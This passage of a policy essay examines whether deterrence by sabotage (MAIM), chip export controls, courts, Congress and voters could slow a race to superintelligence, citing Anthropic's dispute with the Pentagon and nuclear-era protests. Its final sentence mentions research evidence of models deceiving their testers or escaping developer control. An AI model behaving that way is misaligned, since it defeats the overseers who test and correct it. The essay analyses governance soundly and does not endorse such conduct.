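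Sabotage with *s* above 0.2 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, but it doesn't end the race. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium because a state that stopped alone would get 0 instead of 1. A state should hold back only if it thinks its rival will do so with probability above 1 ÷ (5*s*). It has to be 95% sure when *s* is 0.21, just above the threshold, but only 40% sure when *s* is 0.5.

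The example leaves out one benefit of sabotage, which is that a state that held back and disabled its rival's project might be almost as well off as if both had held back. If success restored its payoff to 4, holding back against a racer would be worth 4*s*. If *s* exceeded 0.25, this would be more than 1, so mutual racing would no longer be an equilibrium. Supporters of MAIM have roughly this situation in mind. But AI models are increasingly good at hacking, so a state that had stopped developing them might struggle to sabotage one that hadn't.

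### Would a rival notice in time?

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line, the point at which a project provokes a response. A state must be unable to do what is forbidden without crossing the line, others must be able to monitor it, and everyone must know where it is. Abecassis considers the lack of such a line the main flaw in MAIM.

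One red line Hendrycks has proposed is fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems develop their successors. Abecassis replies that this comes very late in the process and that companies will approach it gradually. If AI systems do slightly more of the research each month, no particular month gives a rival an obvious reason to strike. Even developers, who usually know more than foreign spies, find it hard to predict what a new model will be able to do, and its abilities can grow after training.

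In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think that the important role of AI coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of this gradual approach. They also point out that governments can't count AI systems as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of AI capabilities are imprecise. Two governments could study the same model and reach opposite conclusions about who was ahead.

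Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a threat to punish violations has little force until the state making it can detect them, and it needs inspections to do that.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. The generals haven't specified how destructive, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid.

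The power grid is a weak comparison, however. Everyone would know within minutes that the grid had failed, even if they didn't know how the United States would respond. With automated AI research, a rival may not know whether the forbidden research has happened, so it might act too late or attack a harmless project.

### Would sabotage work, and would anyone dare?

Even if a rival detects the project, Abecassis expects sabotage to only delay it. Developers save copies of their work and can restore an earlier one. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Computing spread over many sites and owners would be even harder to disable. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them.

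A race takes away time to correct faults in AI models, and attacks that delay both sides would not necessarily restore it. Engineers who are cleaning up after an attack aren't looking for faults in their model, and hidden tampering may add new ones. Attacks would also give companies a reason to keep their work secret from the outsiders who might find its faults.

On dispersal, Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI needs data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground site would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. This is a good answer for now, but Rendall and colleagues expect better training methods to eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would leave a saboteur with no obvious target.

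The RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a different problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state that halted its programme would suffer "essentially the same costs" as a victim of sabotage, because it would lose the programme either way. It might as well continue and risk being sabotaged. In the worked example, restraint would then be worth much less than 4. The objection is strongest if the red line covers most advanced AI. If it covers only fully automated research, a state that holds back keeps a valuable AI industry.

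Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM could be useful even if it failed to stop a determined state. The state would have to spend money on protection and might choose less risky methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored every warning, others would at least know its intentions.

A state that doubts limited sabotage would work may threaten a more serious attack. Abecassis thinks MAIM would probably have to rely on attacks beyond the AI project, which are much more likely to lead to war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over "ostensibly harmless activity". They think either might risk war if it saw the other's AI improving explosively, as the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. The threat therefore becomes more believable as the rival's AI advances, but by then it may be too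 late for a small attack to work.

Rehman and his co-authors also warn that a state might attack too early because of poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They have a point, since intelligence agencies will spy on foreign AI projects with or without MAIM. But MAIM works only if governments see a rival's superintelligence project as a threat to their survival. Rendall and colleagues note that many policymakers probably still dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them less likely to start a preventive war. Persuading them otherwise would make MAIM's threats more credible, but it would also make such a war more likely.

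Some critics prefer to make an attack less tempting. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on developments that stabilised the Cold War and propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Their proposal conflicts with MAIM, under which states would leave their largest data centres vulnerable. Resilience might well reduce the risk of war, but Frelinger and Mueller also want to avoid disrupting American progress, so their strategy isn't meant to slow the race.

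### Chip controls as pressure on China

The United States already uses a milder form of coercion against China's AI industry by restricting Chinese access to advanced chips, as it has since October 2022. Anthropic had to obey when the US government used export controls on it, but Chinese companies don't have to obey US orders. The government therefore restrains them by giving orders to their suppliers.

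Chinese companies had a way round these restrictions, which was to rent chips in other countries' data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent this. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, in a press release by BIS (2026), says that the rule brings controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main requirements:

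- A supplier needs a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power.
- The limit is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips and applies to linked data centres as a group.
- Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
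- Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned customers.

The rule may slow at least one Chinese developer considerably. Moonshot AI usually releases a major model every six months. It expects to take a year or more between releases if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That loss may not be total, because some data centres may still get licences.

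A longer interval would give Moonshot more time for corrections, but the interval would be longer only because the company lacked computing power, which safety tests also need. A company short of chips and losing ground might cut back on safety tests first. The rule also does nothing to slow American companies.

Chip controls could help indirectly if a larger lead makes the US government more willing to slow its own companies. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, when two states are evenly matched, neither will pause while the other races unless a catastrophe would be at least 8.9 times as bad as a win would be good. For a state with an 88% chance of winning, that threshold drops to about 1.4, but the threshold for the trailing state to join a pause rises from 1.6 to 3.6. Chip controls could therefore make it easier for the United States to pause alone and harder to persuade China to join.

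Export controls on chips might also push China into a race that it hasn't clearly entered. Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but they warn that it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. A government that loses access to foreign chips has more reason to build its own, and once it succeeds, the controls lose their force. Many of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims. If China can't buy them, it has less to lose from a war that stops their production.

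A threat can restrain China only if China can avoid the harm by complying, and the controls give it no way to do that. Under MAIM, a state's project is safe from attack if it avoids certain kinds of development. BIS made no similar offer to relax the November rule if China limited its frontier AI, so Chinese developers face the same restrictions whether they race or hold back. The United States did relax some chip controls in January 2026, when it began to consider sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists conditions that include enough supply for American buyers, independent testing in the United States and checks on customers, none of which depends on China slowing down.

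## Can courts, legislatures and voters restrain their own government?

A government's own courts, legislators and voters might restrain it even if treaties and foreign threats don't. James Madison described the difficulty in *Federalist* No. 51 (1788), an essay arguing for ratification of the US Constitution. He wrote that a government must be able to control the people it governs, but its founders must also "oblige it to control itself". Madison considered elections the main safeguard, and as a backup he wanted to divide power among officials whose ambition would lead them to resist each other.

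It isn't obvious why a president, who commands soldiers, would obey a judge, who doesn't. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast argues that rulers respect limits when citizens would resist a breach together. In his model, a ruler who violates the rights of one of two groups loses power only if both groups resist.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group loses 6 if the ruler takes away its rights and 1 if it resists. If the ruler attacks group B, group A avoids losing 1 by staying out of it. But a ruler who succeeds against B may attack A next. If A thinks the chance of this is more than one in six, its expected loss from staying out is more than 1, and it does better to help B now. Both groups also have to see the same act as a breach, since a group that resists alone loses 1 without stopping the ruler. Weingast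 thinks constitutions help by setting limits that everyone can recognise.

Most citizens would recognise a cancelled election as a breach, but they have no similarly clear way to recognise when their government is developing AI too fast. They also can't react to a project they have never heard of.

### The steel seizure of 1952

American judges have stopped a president in wartime. On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened the supply of weapons. The steel companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had neither. Truman gave the mills back the same day, and the workers went on strike for about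 seven weeks.

Judges now rely mostly on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had approved an action, uncertain when Congress had said nothing, and weakest when Congress opposed it. Truman was in the weakest position, because in 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize factories in labour disputes and decided against it.

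Truman's lawyers had also rejected the Defense Production Act's seizure procedure as too cumbersome. Congress let that part of the Act lapse in 1953, so using the Act to confiscate AI companies, as Ackerman proposes, would probably conflict with *Youngstown*.

When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, the steel companies could sue because they owned the mills, and they won because Congress had not authorised the seizure. If Congress funded a government-led AI project, the president would be acting with its approval, which is when Justice Jackson, in the steel case, considered presidential power strongest, and there would be no company to object.

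### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The best recent test of the courts is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over the company's limits on using its model for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to change its mind or be labeled a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that might sabotage or spy on the systems it serves. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its model without the limits.

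Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even on non-military work. The legal publication Lawfare found only one earlier public use of the supply chain powers, a 2025 order against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties.

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under one of them, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The other case went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco.

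Lin applied the usual test for retaliation against speech. Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without that motive.

The government's only justification for its three measures was a four-page memorandum, which an official wrote after two of them had been taken. The memorandum attributed the increased risk partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". It also relied on the claim that Anthropic could access its models after the military had installed them, which government lawyers later backed away from. Lin noted that Hegseth talked of compelling Anthropic's help only days before he called the company a threat, and that just after the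 designation a senior official told Anthropic a deal was "very close".

On 27 August Lin ruled that the measures were illegal retaliation, that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond beforehand, and that the company didn't meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. She left the Pentagon free to buy AI from another company.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The 2018 law concerns suppliers who might "manipulate" a system or "deny" its operation, among other things. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind. The majority gave the verbs their neutral dictionary meanings and asked "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.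 ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority also thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress wrote the law for "nefarious actors" who use deception, not for a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The two judges in the majority, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, are Trump appointees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Henderson is also a Republican appointee, so party alone doesn't explain the split.

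| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | One district judge | Three appeals judges, 2–1 |
| Is Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No, under a law specific to the Pentagon | Yes, under the 2018 law |
| Did officials violate its free speech? | Yes | No |
| Did it get a fair procedure? | No | Yes |
| Result | Lin struck down the designation and the wider bans | The court left the designation in place |
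| Next step | The government's appeal, still open in October | Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full court |

In practice the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but Lin's ruling stops the administration from enforcing the wider bans. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and it was still waiting for a decision in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

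If the September ruling survives, it will weaken the company's half of Bostrom's dual veto. A company that openly insists on limits could lose much more than the contract, and its competitors will know that. Anthropic told the court that American companies would risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

Anthropic got the kind of wider support that Weingast considers essential. Although OpenAI had taken a Pentagon contract on the evening of the designation, some of its employees joined Google employees in filing a brief on Anthropic's side. So did trade associations, civil liberties groups, retired military officers and a group of Catholic theologians, according to the court records in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Most had no stake in the disputed contract, but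 many could imagine the government targeting them next.

The judges in both courts were deciding how the government may treat a supplier that says no. They did not decide whether the military should use AI in autonomous weapons or how quickly it should adopt new models.

### What judges can review

Few people in this dispute think that invoking national security should end a court case. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2026) reports that the brief it wrote for 149 former judges argues that ordinary judicial review has no national security exception. Thayer (2026), who criticizes Lin's ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, also accepts that judges may examine security claims, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to what the military must be able to demand from a supplier it depends on.

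The argument is over how far to trust officials. Judges can generally decide:

- what a law means and whether it covers what officials did;
- whether officials followed the required procedure;
- whether they violated a constitutional right, such as free speech;
- whether the evidence supports the reason they gave.

Judges are much more reluctant to decide how serious a threat is. The D.C. Circuit called for "more deference" on "assessments of national security". In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, weighing the financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI during a war. Tuli (2026), in *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext*, wants courts to separate genuine security judgments from excuses before they defer. That is sensible, but Lin could do it only because officials had insulted Anthropic in public.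 A more discreet administration could have taken the same measures and left much less evidence of its motives.

Some government decisions never get a full hearing in court. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court held that judges could not review a president's decision to close the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard, because Congress had left that choice to the president. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* describes two later D.C. Circuit panels that read the case as a broad limit on judicial review. Secrecy can also defeat a lawsuit. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and activists who brought it could not show that the government would intercept their messages. Edward Snowden leaked details of the surveillance about three months later.

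These rules would make it very hard to sue a government laboratory for rushing. If it skipped two months of safety tests on a new model, a worried citizen would have to learn about it, show a concrete injury and name a law that the laboratory had broken. At present there may be no such law. Congress could pass one that required the tests and gave someone, perhaps an independent inspector, the right to sue.

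### Budgets, hearings and disclosure

Congress can act without waiting for someone to sue. Federal agencies can spend only the money Congress gives them, so a majority that thought a government AI project was moving too fast could cut its budget or make funding depend on safety tests. Companies like Anthropic and OpenAI don't face this check, since Congress doesn't pay for most of what they build. This check on government-led projects partly answers premise 5.

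Congress has used its power over spending to leave a technological race. In March 1971 it ended funding for an American supersonic airliner, although Britain and France were already testing Concorde and the Soviet Union had a similar aircraft. Supporters warned that foreigners would take the market. Opponents objected to the cost, the noise and possible damage to the atmosphere, and the Senate sided with them by 51 votes to 46. But losing a market for airliners frightened legislators much less than losing a military advantage would.

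Legislatures find it harder to cut off money for secret programmes. In 2003 Congress stopped funding Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon programme to search personal data for signs of terrorism. Three years later, journalists reported that parts of it had continued at the NSA under other names. In the 1980s, after Congress banned military aid to the Contras, some of Reagan's officials secretly paid for such aid with profits from selling weapons to Iran. An AI project that cost hundreds of billions of dollars would be much harder to hide from the legislators who approve the budget, though they might know little about it beyond its cost.

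Hearings can bring out information that officials would rather keep to themselves, as they did in July when Kessler answered questions about the export control letter to Anthropic. But a committee's majority decides whom to call, and members of the president's party may prefer not to ask. Democrats take over the House in January and will then be able to issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents.

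Adam Conner's article for the Center for American Progress calls on Congress to hold hearings on the June order and on the limited release of GPT-5.6. He accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but he wants any such restriction to come with compulsory disclosure, judicial review, access to the courts and possibly a vote by Congress to override it. He worries that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other. Outsiders could not easily rule this out, because the administration has not published its framework for reviewing models.

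Some on the libertarian right have a similar concern. In *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londoño (2026) writes for the Cato Institute that policymakers have moved quickly to restrain AI companies, while the government's power to punish those companies "faces few clear limits". He thinks this endangers free expression and that guardrails on the government are as urgent as guardrails on AI companies.

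The override would be the hardest of Conner's limits to use. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by its own vote alone and must send a measure to the president. If the president vetoes it, Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. Trump vetoed the measure, and the House fell well short of two-thirds. A law under which each restriction expired after, say, 60 days unless Congress renewed it would be stronger, because the president would then need Congress to act to keep a restriction in place.

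Conner and Londoño focus mostly on the government's power over companies. The limits they propose would do little to slow a military agency that wanted to adopt AI faster. They could even weaken premise 2, since a president who ordered the whole industry to wait six months would have to defend the order in court and perhaps before Congress. But a president with a clear law to rely on would also have a better chance of winning.

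### Did protest slow the nuclear arms race?

Voters and protesters have tried to slow a dangerous race before. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific scattered fallout on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Scientists later found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in milk and in children's teeth. The chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists, and in November 1961 tens of thousands of American women marched in protest. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

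The historian Lawrence Wittner argues in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997) that the campaign against nuclear testing did much to bring about the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, also gave the campaigners much of the credit. Marc Trachtenberg instead argues in *A Constructed Peace* (1999) that the treaty was part of a settlement between the great powers over Germany and helped to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands. The Cuban Missile Crisis had also frightened both governments the year before.

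These explanations are compatible, and the terms of the treaty fit Wittner's rather well. It banned the tests that put strontium in milk but allowed underground testing. The United States carried out about two-thirds of its 1,054 nuclear tests after signing it, nearly all of them underground, and the protests faded. So the campaign probably helped end a harm that parents could understand and scientists could measure, but it did not stop the arms race.

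The nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s tried to stop the arms race itself by asking the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons at the same time. About a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, and that autumn voters approved freeze proposals in eight of the nine states that voted on them. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in 1983. President Reagan, who opposed the freeze, was re-elected in 1984 with 49 states.

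The freeze never happened, but Reagan signed the INF Treaty in 1987, and historians disagree about why. Wittner again credits the protesters. Jeffrey Knopf, in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), argues more narrowly that public pressure pushed a reluctant administration into arms talks. Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), puts more weight on Reagan's own fear of nuclear war, especially after a NATO exercise in November 1983 that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations for a real attack. Reagan's admirers often think his military build-up forced Moscow to negotiate, which would mean the protesters were wrong about what would work.

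Knopf's claim seems the safest, because Reagan opened talks on long-range missiles in June 1982, when the movement was near its height and before the war scare or Gorbachev's rise to power. But talks are a modest achievement, and the deep cuts came only after the Soviet leadership had changed.

### What Americans want from AI policy in 2026

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said it was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026).

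Numbers like these don't show how people would vote. In the early 1980s around 70% of Americans told pollsters they supported a nuclear freeze, and 59% of voters then chose to re-elect a president who opposed it. If voters resembled the people in the polls, at least 29% of them must have supported the freeze and still voted for him. Someone who says AI is moving too fast may still care more about prices, or change their mind on hearing that China won't slow down.

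However, on 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centre construction, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents cite electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

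As with fallout, people can see these harms near their homes. A company that loses a vote in one town can try another, but if enough towns refuse, developers may have to wait longer for the computing power to train their next models. That would slow American AI development much as chip controls slow China's, with the same drawback for safety tests. A developer could also build abroad, or a future federal law could override the towns in the name of national security.

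### Secrecy and fear of a rival

Voters can punish a government only for what they know about. Scientists outside the government could measure strontium-90 from nuclear tests in baby teeth, but nobody can tell from outside a data centre whether the model inside is dangerous or whether its developers skipped safety tests. If the project is classified, voters may learn of its faults only after an accident.

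The news that does reach voters may make them want to go faster. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, many Americans believed it was also ahead in long-range missiles. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960 and won a very close election. Satellite photographs soon showed that the United States was ahead, but he enlarged the American missile force anyway. A sudden Chinese success in AI could have a similar effect on the 64%, and politicians who wanted a bigger AI budget would have a reason to exaggerate it.

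Public pressure may also restrain an open society while a closed one carries on. In 1961 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, urged Nikita Khrushchev not to resume nuclear tests. Khrushchev told him to leave politics to the politicians. Soviet voters could not object, and that October their government exploded the largest bomb ever tested.

But closed societies sometimes show restraint before open ones do. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and kept the moratorium for 18 months, although the United States refused to join. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista argues that Soviet scientists with Western contacts helped persuade him. The new leader was willing to listen to scientists, though their advice was no more expert than it had been in Sakharov's day.

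Political scientists have also found that some dictators face constraints at home. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Jessica Weeks sorted dictatorships by whether a civilian or a soldier was in charge and whether other members of the elite could remove the leader. Civilian regimes whose leaders had to answer to an elite started military conflicts no more often than democracies did, while personal dictatorships and military juntas started more. This is only indirect evidence about AI, because a party elite can see that its leader has lost a war but may not notice that engineers are cutting corners. The elite may also want to win the AI race as much as the leader does.

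China after Mao fitted Weeks's constrained type fairly well, but it fits less well now. Xi removed the presidential term limit in 2018 and filled the top leadership with allies in 2022. No independent Chinese court could hear a case like Anthropic's. Public anger still matters at times. The government abandoned its strict Covid controls within weeks of the November 2022 protests, though the economic cost and a very infectious variant had already made them hard to keep up. Public pressure can also work against restraint. In *Powerful Patriots* (2014), Jessica Chen Weiss shows that Beijing has tolerated some nationalist protests partly to convince foreign governments that it cannot safely compromise. The Communist Party is more likely to slow AI development because it fears losing its own control than because of public pressure. American campaigners have no say in that decision, but Chinese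 officials can read any evidence American researchers publish that models deceive their testers or escape their developers' control.
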